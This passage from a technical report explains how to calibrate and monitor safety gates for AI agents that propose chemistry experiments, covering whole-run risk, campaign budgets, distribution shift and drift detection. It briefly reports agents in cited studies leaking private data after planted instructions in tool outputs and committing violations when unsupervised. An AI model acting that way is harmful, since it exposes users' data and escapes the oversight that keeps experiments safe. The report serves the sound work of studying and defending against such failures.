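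The credential role was too rare to calibrate separately at 1%. Each calibration set had at most 22 credential fields, and some had none, so Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands. The 1% guarantee covers the pool, not credentials alone, although they observed no credential violations. Even combined, the six models produced only about 91 credential fields, enough to support a limit of about 3%.

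A chemistry proposal also has fields, such as reagent, temperature, concentration, rate of addition and scale, and an average over all proposals can likewise hide a high error rate in a small group of them. If one proposal in ten is for more than 100 grams, a 1% limit on the average allows up to 10% of these large experiments to be both unsafe and accepted. Since an accident with 100 grams does more damage than one with 100 milligrams, it makes sense to calibrate large experiments separately, with a smaller α, while still treating each proposal as one case.

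Thresholds for single fields are a poorer fit for experiment proposals. A person can tell that an email's recipient is wrong by comparing it with the request, whatever the rest of the email contains. But most chemical hazards depend on several fields at once, as in the running example, so a gate that checks each field separately would have to reject safe proposals to stop the dangerous combinations.

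Replacing a flagged value with a trusted one can create a hazard. Suppose a proposal calls for adding the reagent slowly, the gate flags the unusual feed rate, and the system restores the laboratory's default of adding everything at once. The worst-case temperature then rises from 90 °C to 160 °C. Field thresholds also don't help when the model leaves out "dropwise", because there is no value to score, and Rahman and colleagues exclude omitted actions from their guarantee.

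Field thresholds could still catch errors confined to a single field, such as a reagent other than the one the chemist requested, or a quantity in grams when the chemist asked for milligrams. The request contains the correct value in these cases, as it does for an email recipient, so a labeler can compare the proposal with the request instead of taking a calorimeter measurement.

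## Extending the guarantee to whole runs and long campaigns

In most of the examples so far, each case was a finished proposal. An agent produces that proposal through searches, lookups and calculations, which can introduce errors before the proposal reaches the gate. A laboratory may also carry out hundreds of proposals, so a risk that is small for one proposal can become large over a campaign.

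### Errors before the final proposal

In the running example, the reaction releases 100 kJ per mole. Suppose a database lists this as 24 kcal, and the agent overlooks the unit and uses 24 kJ. The agent then calculates a worst-case temperature of 60 + 2 × 24 / 2 = 84 °C instead of 160 °C, and proposes adding all the reagent at once at 60 °C. Nothing in the proposal looks wrong. If the hazard model takes the heat of reaction from the agent's notes, the score is also 84 °C, and a gate at 108 °C lets the proposal through.

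*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which failures typically began early and showed symptoms late. In an older GPT-4 system it also cites, edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Errors at different steps are therefore not independent, so multiplying the steps' success rates does not give the run's success rate.

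For the same reason, reliable confidence scores for single steps are not enough to give a reliable score for the whole run, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose each of two steps is correct 90% of the time. Both are correct in 90% of runs if the errors always coincide, in 81% if they are independent, and in 80% if they never coincide. In tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues also found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

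### Calibrating the complete run

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, avoid the problem by treating each complete run as one case. Every step gets a risk score s between 0 and 1, from a tool's error flag or a separate checking program, for example. The score for the run is

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T)

where T is the number of steps. If the lookup scores 0.30, the calculation 0.05 and the final proposal 0.10, then S = 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.40. A gate that saw only the final proposal would use 0.10. Long runs get high scores even when no step stands out, since twenty steps at 0.05 give 0.64.

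After the run, an audit labels each step, and the run counts as failed if any step failed. The loss is 1 if the run failed and the gate accepted it, and 0 otherwise. The usual conformal risk control rule then sets the threshold, with n as the number of audited runs. The theorem bounds the expected loss at α if the complete runs are exchangeable. Steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, because the proof uses only the run-level loss. S would be the probability of at least one error if the step scores were accurate and the errors independent, but the guarantee needs neither condition.

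Opoku and Banahene also show what a check of the final output can miss. Let A be 1 if the gate accepts the run, V be 1 if the final output is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed. Then

E[A × failure] = E[A × V] + E[A × (1 − V) × U]

The last term is the hidden upstream risk. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, the gate accepts 50 with a visibly unsafe proposal and another 40 whose proposals look fine but rest on a wrong lookup. Checking only the final proposals gives a risk of 5%, but the risk for complete runs is 9%.

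How much the hidden term matters depends on how the final proposals are labeled. If the labels come from calorimetry, the unit mistake above counts as an unsafe proposal, so the ordinary bound covers it. The hidden term then contains only runs that ended safely despite an error, and any harm done during a run. If a reviewer labels proposals from their text, the hidden term can include real hazards. Step scores help in either case, because a gate that uses them can stop a run with a doubtful lookup without becoming stricter for the others.

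The experiments used a target of 8%. Each changed the conditions after calibration by making retrieval or tools less reliable, and measured the share of all runs that the gate accepted and that had failed:

| Test | Final output only | Whole run, fixed rule | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Simulated retrieval and tool use | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
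| Retrieval task built from public data | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scripted question answering | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| "Live" agent | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

The full method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. The "live" test is the only one with a running agent loop, and it used no language model. Instead, a program retrieved passages from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension dataset, and called a simple counting tool. In this test, the fixed whole-run rule had almost three times the target risk. That contradicts the paper's summary that risk falls below the target once calibration includes retrieval and tools. It is consistent with the theorem, because the shifted runs were not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

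The full method met the target in that test by stopping 86.4% of the shifted runs. Of the 13.6% it accepted, about 40% had failed (0.055 / 0.136). The tests support calibrating on more than the final output, but they provide little evidence about language-model agents and none about chemistry.

### Harm from combined actions

A sequence of steps can be unsafe even when each step is acceptable by itself. For example, if an agent empties an acidic mixture into a waste bottle and sends bleach to the same bottle ten experiments later, the two mix and release chlorine. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes the same pattern in office software, where an agent that looks up customer records and then shares a summary can leak private data. All the agents in its experiments eventually committed a violation when left unsupervised.

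*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a gate for this kind of harm. The gate scores every action before it happens and stops the run at the first score above a threshold. A harm ledger lists harmful events defined in advance. The loss is 1 if any of them occurred before the stop, even if the agent later repaired the damage. A looser threshold can never shorten the run, so the loss is monotone and the standard rule works with n as the number of recorded runs.

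The choice of loss matters. If a run has 20 actions and one of them completes a leak, only 5% of its actions are harmful. A gate calibrated to keep the harmful share of actions within 5% could therefore let every such run finish. Yu and colleagues observed this on AgentDojo, a test suite in which an agent does office tasks while tool outputs may contain planted instructions. They used 984 recorded runs from each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. With Qwen2.5 and a 5% limit, calibrating on the harmful share of actions kept that share at 2.7%, but 13.3% of runs contained a harmful event, the same as with no gate. Calibrating on whole runs reduced the share of runs with a harmful event to 3.5%.

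The gate also needs enough history to recognize the combination. Suppose 20% of runs end in a harmful action, the other 80% end in a harmless one, and the two kinds of run look identical to the gate throughout. To keep the risk at 5%, the gate can let through at most a quarter of the harmful actions, so it must also block at least three quarters of the harmless ones. G-CARB traces which earlier records feed into the proposed action and gives only those to the scorer. In constructed test cases, it stopped all the leaks and none of the harmless runs, while a scorer with the full history stopped a third of the harmless ones.

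On AgentDojo, this selection did no better than choosing the same number of records at random. At the 5% limit, both methods stopped about half of the Qwen2.5 runs and nearly all of the Qwen3 runs. With random records, the Qwen2.5 agent finished 16.8% of its tasks without help, compared with 43.6% with no gate.

The guarantee covers only events on the list, and Yu and colleagues did not check their automatic event detection against human labels. In the constructed cases, a previously calibrated gate let every leak through when they removed both the text matches and the recorded links between actions. A laboratory that doesn't log the contents of its waste bottles would have the same problem.

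Calibration also needs runs recorded without a gate, including some that ended in harm. This is acceptable for office software, but a laboratory would have to use simulations or small-scale tests. The recorded runs represent gated runs only if the gate does nothing until it stops the run. If the gate sends warnings or requests a revised proposal, it changes the agent's later actions, and the laboratory has to collect new runs with those interventions in place.

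### From one proposal to a campaign

Suppose each proposal has a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing the gate, and a campaign submits 200 independent proposals. The expected number of unsafe experiments is 200 × 0.01 = 2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. A run of four proposals has a 3.9% chance of at least one. A laboratory that reports a "1% risk" therefore has to specify whether the risk is per proposal, per run or per campaign.

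A campaign budget works in the other direction. If the laboratory accepts a 5% chance of any unsafe experiment in the campaign, it can divide this by the number of proposals and use α = 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025 for each one. With 50 runs as the cases instead, the tolerance would be 0.001 per run. These are the figures for 200 proposals:

| Tolerance per proposal | Expected unsafe experiments | Chance of at least one | Minimum calibration cases |
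| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 10 | over 99.9% | 19 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 87% | 99 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 18% | 999 |
| 0.00025 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 3,999 |

The third column assumes independence and a true risk equal to the tolerance. The expected numbers are upper limits that hold even without independence, as long as each proposal is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Dividing the budget is also valid without independence, because the chance of at least one event can't exceed the expected number of events.

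Dependence between experiments can make an incident less likely but worse. In an extreme case, 1% of campaigns use a wrong database entry that makes all 200 experiments unsafe, and the rest have no unsafe experiments. The expected number of unsafe experiments per campaign is still two, but the chance of at least one is only 1%.

Using the same gate throughout a campaign has a milder effect of this kind, because the true risk varies from one calibration set to another. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.01, the chance of at least one unsafe experiment, averaged over calibration sets, is about 67% instead of 87%, and campaigns with any unsafe experiments have three on average.

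The laboratory could also treat each past campaign as one case, with a loss of 1 if the gate would have let any unsafe experiment through. At α = 0.05 this needs at least 19 campaigns, or 3,800 proposals, nearly as many as before. Feedback between experiments in a campaign breaks exchangeability between single proposals, but this method allows it as long as the campaigns themselves are exchangeable. The gate would have to end the campaign at its first rejection, for the same reason as in G-CARB.

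When harm requires several events in sequence, the risk also depends on what persists between experiments. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, and its formulas also apply to the waste bottle. Suppose each experiment has a 1% chance of adding acid to an empty bottle and, once acid is there, a 1% chance of adding bleach. If someone replaces the bottle whenever the experiment after the acid adds no bleach, the chance that any bottle receives both within 200 experiments is at most 2%. If nobody ever replaces it, the chance is about 60%.

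Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure also affects how much we can conclude from tests with no successes. In one example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a task has four steps, and the agent failed all ten tests of each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support, with 97.5% confidence, a risk of at most 1% that it completes the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only ten attempts.

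### Counting samples until the first unsafe one

The lower bounds of Davidov and colleagues, which predict how many responses a model will give before the first unsafe one, address repetition directly. The difficulty is that unsafe responses may be rare. If one response in a million is unsafe, ten responses per prompt will almost certainly show nothing. Davidov and colleagues borrow from survival analysis, the statistics of medical studies that end before every patient has had the event in question. If no unsafe response appears, they record how many responses they had drawn when they stopped. The procedure is:

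1. Train a model to predict, for each prompt and each probability τ, the number of responses within which the first unsafe one will appear with probability τ. (The training used 500 responses per prompt.)
2. For each calibration prompt, decide at random, with a known probability π, whether to sample it at all. If so, draw responses until one is unsafe or until the number reaches the prediction for a generous τ such as 20%, up to a fixed cap.
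3. For each smaller τ, estimate how often the first unsafe response came earlier than predicted. Each such failure counts as 1/π failures, to make up for the prompts not sampled.
4. Use the largest τ for which this estimate is at most α, provided the estimates for all smaller values are too.

The probabilities π minimize the average of 1/π for a fixed expected number of responses. Apart from the cap at 1, π is proportional to 1/√r, where r is the number of responses the prompt would need, so a prompt that needs 400 responses is sampled half as often as one that needs 100. In the toxicity test, a simpler scheme that ignored the prompts gave invalid bounds when the budget was small, while the optimized one worked at every budget.

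The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. With probability 1 − δ, the bounds hold for at least a fraction

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ) / n)

of new prompts, where γ is the largest possible weight 1/π. The test had about 20,000 calibration prompts. With γ = 10, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees only 72%. With 199 prompts it guarantees 57%, even if every prompt is sampled (γ = 1).

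Since only the prompts have to be independent, a laboratory could treat a campaign as the "prompt" and its experiments as the "responses". It could then use the bound to determine how many experiments could run before a safety review. But this would require many independent campaigns with a label for every experiment, which is realistic only in simulation.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from test queries. It estimates the probability that each query produces a harmful response, then uses the growth of the largest probabilities to forecast failures among many more queries. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. One of the behaviors was helping users with dangerous chemical synthesis, which concerns misuse rather than accidental overheating. A laboratory can use such a forecast to anticipate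 failures it has not yet seen, but the forecast lacks the distribution-free guarantee of a conformal bound.

### Anytime-valid bounds

The standard rule can give a threshold that is too loose for nearly half of all calibration sets, and a laboratory that recalibrates every week as new test results arrive will use many thresholds. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, offer a method that guarantees

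P( true risk ≤ α at every calibration size ) ≥ 1 − δ

It requires the average calibration loss to be at most α − γₙ, where γₙ is a safety margin that shrinks as the sample grows. For a yes-or-no loss and α up to 0.5, the margin is

γₙ = 1.44 × √(α(1 − α)h / n), with h = 2 log(log₂(n/m) + 1) + log(π² / 6δ)

Here π is the constant 3.14…, and m is the smallest sample size for which the margin is no larger than α. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, m is 111, so a gate calibrated on fewer than 111 cases rejects everything. In the running example with 199 cases, the gate may pass only one unsafe calibration proposal instead of nine, and its threshold drops from 108 °C to 87 °C.

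With 1,000 cases, the standard rule allows 49 unsafe proposals through and the anytime-valid rule allows 26. A correction that gives the same 90% confidence for one fixed sample size allows 31, so most of the reduction comes from requiring high confidence, and the rest from requiring it at every sample size. The anytime-valid rule lets the laboratory recalibrate as often as it likes and keep the most permissive threshold it has found. The method assumes independent cases. It bounds the risk per proposal, so at α = 0.05 a campaign of 200 proposals may still produce ten unsafe experiments on average.

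Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, instead bound the share of failures among the outputs that one system has released so far. Their method works like a bet that each threshold is safe. The bettor starts with 1 unit. With α = 0.05 and a fixed moderate bet, each safe output that passes the threshold multiplies the money by 1.026, and each unsafe one halves it. If the threshold's true failure rate is α or higher, the money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, however often the laboratory checks. For one threshold and δ = 0.05, the bettor needs 20 units, which takes 116 safe outputs if none fail, plus about 27 more for each failure.

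Khosravi and Huo's method bounds the share of experiments run that were unsafe, which ordinary conformal risk control doesn't do. But the bound exceeds α by an amount that shrinks only as more outputs are released. After 200 releases with δ = 0.05, the main term of this excess is about 16 percentage points times an unspecified constant. The method also needs a verdict on every output that a candidate threshold would accept, including those the current gate held back. Khosravi and Huo assume an automatic verifier, such as a rule that checks drug dosages, but a laboratory would have to test the rejected proposals too.

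The same inequality can be used to raise an alarm during a run. The E-valuator method, which *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarizes, divides the likelihood of the step scores so far in failed runs by their likelihood in successful runs, and raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α. At most a fraction α of successful runs then trigger a false alarm, no matter how many times the system checks. This limit holds exactly only if both distributions are known. If the threshold is estimated from calibration runs, the limit holds only with high probability over the calibration sample.

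ToolChain-CRC includes a similar alarm. Both methods guarantee a limit on false alarms but not on missed hazards, so an alarm that never sounds would satisfy the guarantee. Early detection may also be hard, since *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a score that, early in a run, barely distinguished good from bad runs of the same task. An alarm can stop some bad runs sooner, but the limit on unsafe experiments still has to come from the calibrated gate.

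## Exchangeability and ordinary shifts in prompts, models and chemistry

A calibrated gate limits unsafe experiments only while new proposals come from the same process as the calibration set. Laboratories change that process in the ordinary course of work. A chemist takes up a new class of substrates, a supplier replaces the language model, or someone connects another database. What such a distribution shift does to the bound depends on which part of the process has changed. (Deliberate manipulation, and proposals that depend on earlier results, raise further problems.)

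### Which part of the process changes

A case starts as a request. The proposer turns it into a proposal, the hazard model computes a score, and the labeling rule declares the proposal safe or unsafe. Ordinary changes can enter at each of these points:

| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| New substrate class | Different requests arrive |
| Larger scale | Different requests arrive, and the same recipe may carry a different hazard |
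| Reworded prompts | The same chemistry reaches the proposer as different text, so proposals may differ |
| Update of the proposer | The same request leads to different proposals |
| New tool or database | The same request leads to different proposals, and scores change too if the hazard model uses the tool |
| Update of the hazard model | The same proposal gets a different score |

Scale affects the hazard because a vessel's volume grows faster than its surface area. A vessel with 1,000 times the volume has about a tenth of the cooling surface per liter, so a feed rate that suits a flask may overheat a reactor.

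If only the mix of requests changes, the result is covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the input X changes but the distribution of the outcome Y for a given X does not. When X is the request, updating the proposer breaks this condition because the same request now leads to different outcomes.

A hazard-model update is the easiest change to handle. The stored proposals and their labels are still valid, so the laboratory can rescore the proposals with the new model and compute a new threshold without new tests. This works only if nobody used those proposals or labels to train or choose the new model.

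### How far the risk can rise

Let P be the distribution that the calibration cases came from and Q the one that new cases come from. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.10, the best possible pairing of cases from P with cases from Q would make 90% of the pairs match exactly.

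For a loss between 0 and B, a bound on the new risk takes three steps:

1. Fix a threshold t. The average loss equals the area under the curve of P(L(t) > s) as s runs from 0 to B.
2. At each s, the probability that the loss exceeds s differs between the two processes by at most TV(P, Q). The two areas therefore differ by at most B × TV(P, Q).
3. If the new case is independent of the calibration set, step 2 holds for whatever threshold the calibration set produces. Averaged over calibration sets, the risk under P is at most α.

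The result is

new risk ≤ α + B × TV(P, Q)

With α = 0.01, B = 1 and a distance of 0.10, the new risk could be as high as 0.11, eleven times the tolerance. Distances can easily be larger. In the Liverpool experiment, attaching background files changed the model's probability of proposing one surfactant by an estimated 50 percentage points, so the distance between the two sets of proposals was probably near 0.5 or above.

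The bound describes the worst case, in which all the displaced probability lands on unsafe proposals that the gate accepts. Knowing more about the shift gives a better figure. Suppose 95% of requests still come from the old process, with a risk of 1%, and 5% come from a new class in which 40% of cases end in an accepted unsafe proposal. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0295

or about 3%. The distance here is at most 0.05, so the general bound gives 6%. Two of the three percentage points come from the new class, and making the gate perfect on the old classes would not remove them. If the laboratory recognizes the new class and sends it to a chemist, the risk from automatic approvals drops to 0.95%.

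The loss depends only on the score and the label, so the relevant distance is between the joint distributions of the two. A new wording that changes neither leaves this distance at zero. The laboratory can get a lower limit on the distance from scores alone. For example, if the share of proposals scoring below 80 °C rises from 20% to 35%, the distance is at least 0.15. Similar scores don't give an upper limit, because the labels may have changed. For a proposer update, the laboratory can get an upper limit by running both versions on the same requests. If they produce the same procedure with the same score for 90% of requests, the distance is at most about 0.10, apart from sampling error.

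### Weights fixed in advance

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow the calibration cases to come from different processes and to depend on one another. The user gives each case a weight w between 0 and 1, with higher weights for cases that probably resemble the new one. For a gate with a yes-or-no loss, which is a special case of split conformal prediction, the rule becomes

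(1 + Σ wᵢLᵢ(t)) / (1 + Σ wᵢ) ≤ α

and the risk exceeds α by at most

Σ wᵢ × TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here Z is the sequence of all cases, including the new one, and Zⁱ is Z with case i and the new case swapped. The bound holds for any joint distribution, but the user must fix the weights without looking at the data. If the cases are independent, the distance between the distributions of Z and Zⁱ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

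The conformal risk control paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues has a third bound, which adds up the distances for all calibration cases instead of averaging them. The three differ greatly for a yes-or-no loss and 199 calibration cases, each at a distance of 0.10 from the new one:

| Bound | Assumptions | Largest excess over α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α + B × TV | Calibration cases drawn independently from one process, new case independent of them | 0.10 |
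| Barber and colleagues, equal weights | None in general, but independent cases for this figure | 0.19 |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Independent cases | 19.9 |

An excess above 1 is uninformative. For a sudden change after calibration, the simple bound is the best of the three. Fixed weights help when the calibration set includes cases from before and after a change. Suppose 100 of the 199 cases come from an older model version at a distance of 0.10, and 99 come from the current version. With equal weights, the excess is at most 100 × 0.19 / 200 = 0.095. Giving each old case a weight of 0.1 lowers this bound to 10 × 0.19 / 110 = 0.017. The lower weights also reduce the effective sample size. Even with no unsafe proposals accepted, the left side of the rule rises from 1/200 to 1/110, which is just low enough to permit α = 0.01.

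If the cases are exchangeable, fixed weights preserve the original guarantee. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies the same approach to risk control, so it would be the natural choice for severity-weighted losses.

### Reweighting for a known change in requests

When the laboratory knows how the mix of requests has changed, it can correct for the change instead of only bounding the damage. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by the likelihood ratio w(X), which is the probability of its input under the new process divided by its probability under the old one. In the risk-control version by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the gate for a new input x uses the largest threshold for which

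(B × w(x) + Σ w(Xᵢ)Lᵢ(t)) / (w(x) + Σ w(Xᵢ)) ≤ α

The expected loss is then at most α under the new process if the ratios are correct and outcomes for a given input have not changed.

Suppose that 179 of the 199 proposals in the running example concern mild reactions and 20 concern strongly exothermic ones. The old mix of requests was 90% mild and 10% exothermic, and the new mix is half and half. The ratio of new share to old share is 0.5/0.9 for mild cases and 0.5/0.1 for exothermic ones. Only the relative size of these ratios matters, so each mild proposal can have weight 1 and each exothermic one weight 9, for a total weight of 179 + 180 = 359.

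The old gate at 108 °C lets through nine unsafe calibration proposals. If three of them are exothermic, the estimated risk under the new mix is (6 + 3 × 9) / 359 = 9.2%, well above the 5% tolerance. Suppose those three have scores of 88, 97 and 104 °C. The weighted rule then gives:

| New proposal | Largest permitted weighted count | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 17 | 96 °C |
| Exothermic | 9.4 | 87 °C |

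The gate is stricter for an exothermic proposal because the new case's own possible loss also has a weight of 9.

Weighting reduces the information in the sample. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which is 359² / (179 + 20 × 81), or about 72, in this example. At α = 0.01 the gate would reject every exothermic proposal, since the left side of the rule is at least 9/368 = 2.4% even when no calibration proposal causes a loss.

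Using one weight for each of the two classes assumes that the distribution of requests within each class has not changed. Tibshirani and colleagues note that this kind of structure makes the ratio much easier to estimate, because it depends only on the class rather than the full input. Setting a separate threshold for each class requires no ratio and stays valid for any mix of classes, if each class has enough cases. When the class is uncertain, a classifier can estimate it. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) takes this approach and includes a test on detecting language-model hallucinations. Both the standard and adapted methods had average recall close to the target, but the standard method's recall varied more across shifts.

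Without classes, the laboratory can train a classifier to distinguish old requests from new ones. If the classifier gives a request probability p of being new, its weight is p / (1 − p). This method needs many unlabeled requests but no experiments. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise with five input variables and a 90% coverage target. An artificial shift reduced coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%. Weighting by the true likelihood ratio restored it to 90.8%, and weighting by estimated ratios gave 91.0%.

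Text has far more than five dimensions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the ratios from embeddings (numerical summaries of prompts) and regularizes the weights. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the method achieved better coverage than standard conformal prediction when the subject changed. Its guarantee is a bound on coverage, so a laboratory would still have to check how well the embeddings capture differences in hazard.

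### When reweighting cannot help

Reweighting only changes how much each calibration case counts. If the calibration set comes from a process that never produces peroxide requests, the likelihood ratio for a peroxide request is infinite, and no weighting of the other cases can show how peroxides behave.

The gate's decision then depends on the classifier. Suppose the classifier flags the new request as unfamiliar, with p = 0.99, and gives every calibration request p = 0.01. The new request has a weight of 99 and the 199 old ones have a total weight of 2, so the left side of the rule is at least 98% and the gate rejects the proposal. But if the embedding places the peroxide close to a harmless ether, all the weights stay near 1 and the gate behaves as though nothing had changed.

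Opoku and Banahene state that no method can certify the same risk after drift without assuming some connection between old and new cases. They assume that similar agent runs have similar risks, and compute a warning margin from the distance between old and new runs and the effective sample size. In a simulated test with an 8% target, the median margin after the shift was 67.5 percentage points, although the observed risk was 0.3%. Such a margin can indicate that the calibration data no longer support the gate, but it is far too wide to certify a useful limit.

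Weights based on requests also don't account for changes in how the system answers them. If the requests stay the same but the proposer is replaced, every weight is 1. The laboratory could instead base the weights on proposals, since the hazard of a fully specified procedure doesn't depend on which model wrote it. With open models, it can compute the probability of each stored text under both versions. But the ratio of these probabilities varies more for longer texts, which reduces the effective sample size. If the logarithm of the ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, 300-token proposals reduce the effective sample size to about 47% of the original. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it shrinks by a factor of about 160,000.

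### Measured losses from a change of settings

Such a change can do a lot of damage even when the trained model stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the quantization (the number of bits used to store the model's weights). They tested eight small open models on four tasks with fixed lists of answers, using three levels of quantization and four temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0.

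A constructed example shows the mechanism. Their main conformal score is one minus the probability of the correct answer. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1, and the third is correct, so the score is 0.80. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which raises the score to 0.89. A threshold of 0.85 set at temperature 1 would now exclude the correct answer.

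These are average coverages for deployment with 4-bit weights at temperature 0.5, with a target of 90%:

| Calibration | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same settings as deployment | 90.2% | 91.2% |
| Other settings, average | 63.9% | 82.7% |
| Other settings, worst | 50.8% | 78.9% |
| All settings pooled | 68.6% | 81.8% |

Deployment at low temperature was the most sensitive case. Across all four deployment temperatures, Doula and Mühlhäuser's mismatched average on MMLU-Pro was 84.2%. On a task of choosing phone functions, average losses were only a few points. The size and even the direction of the effect varied between models and tasks, so a laboratory can't assume that a given change is harmless or conservative.

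One remedy in the study calibrates a threshold for every setting and uses the most cautious one. This restored target coverage in nearly all cases but made the prediction sets larger. A gate would use the lowest threshold. The laboratory can rescore one set of labeled proposals under each setting if only the hazard model's settings vary, but it needs separate proposals and labels for each setting if the proposer's settings vary.

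These experiments kept the answer key fixed, so they measured a change in scoring. They did not include reworded prompts, new model versions or chemistry. A new proposer changes the procedures themselves, which can raise the risk even if the hazard model works as before.

### Detecting a shift

A laboratory won't know about every change in advance, but it can monitor for signs of one. A conformal test martingale bets against exchangeability, in the same way that the method of Khosravi and Huo bets on the safety of a threshold. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the following version:

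1. Compute a conformal score for each new case, such as the shortfall in the estimated temperature. Let p be the fraction of cases so far, including the new one, with a larger conformal score, breaking ties at random.
2. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average.
3. Multiply the bettor's money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε chosen between −1 and 1 before p is known. A negative ε wins when new shortfalls are unusually large.
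4. Raise an alarm when the money reaches c times the starting amount.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c, so c = 100 gives a limit of 1%.

The delay depends on how much the change shifts the p-values. If every new case has p near 0.05, a bet with ε = −1 multiplies the money by 1.45 each time and triggers the alarm after 13 cases. In the earlier mixture, only 5% of cases are new, so even if all of those have p near 0, the best constant bet of this form needs about 1,300 cases to trigger the alarm. By then, the new class has produced about 26 accepted unsafe proposals. A bet concentrated on p-values below 0.01 could need only about 80 cases, but someone would have to design it for that kind of change.

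Prinster and colleagues measured, on three real datasets, how long it took to detect an artificial change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. At a 1% false-alarm limit, the average delay was about 115 to 190 cases, compared with 475 to 813 for a method that tracked the error rate directly. The shorter delays would be 29 to 48 working days for a laboratory that labels four mixtures a day.

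A late change can take longer to detect because the bettor loses money before it happens. If the money has fallen to a thousandth of the starting amount, detection takes 31 cases instead of the 13 above. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the standard method's delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their method starts a new bet at every time step, so one bet begins close to the change with its stake intact, and the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) reports a simulation with a sharp change, in which two newer methods had median delays of 11 and 12 cases, compared with 17 for the standard one.

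An alarm is evidence that the cases are no longer exchangeable, not that the gate has become unsafe. In one WATCH experiment on medical spending, the standard martingale raised an alarm even though the shift had increased coverage. WATCH's weighted version, which adapts to mild changes in the inputs, did not raise one. WATCH also runs a second monitor on the inputs alone. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the new inputs are probably too different for reweighting. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) treats the response to an alarm, such as retraining or recalibration, as a separate decision.

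The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence, because a monitor can detect only changes that affect its score. If the proposer starts to omit "dropwise" and the hazard model does not account for the rate of addition, a monitor on hazard scores will not detect the change. A monitor on shortfalls could, but it needs calorimetry results, including some from proposals that the gate rejected. A laboratory can run both monitors, using hazard scores for quick warnings and a random sample of calorimetry tests to find hazards that the scores miss.

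### Recalibrating after an update

The laboratory can handle a planned update without waiting for an alarm. Until it has a new threshold, it can keep using the old version or send all the new version's proposals to a chemist.

Some old labels can still be used with a new proposer. Suppose the laboratory runs the new proposer once on each of the 199 stored requests, and 120 of the new proposals match the old ones in every quantity that affects the hazard, including the order and rate of addition. These 120 keep the old labels. Of the other 79, suppose 45 score at or below the current gate of 108 °C. If the laboratory keeps the gate at or below 108 °C, only these 45 need testing, because the other 34 score above the gate and so cause no loss.

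Suppose 11 unsafe proposals pass the gate, five from the matching proposals and six from the 45 tested ones. The rule at α = 0.05 permits nine, so the gate must be stricter. All 199 cases count toward n, and the usual guarantee applies to the new version if the stored requests still represent incoming requests and nobody has used them to tune the system.

A new substrate class has no old labels to carry over, so its proposals should go to a chemist until the class has enough labeled cases to calibrate its own gate.

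## Proposals that depend on earlier results

In a campaign, the agent itself shifts the distribution, because good results often lead it toward conditions that nobody has tested.

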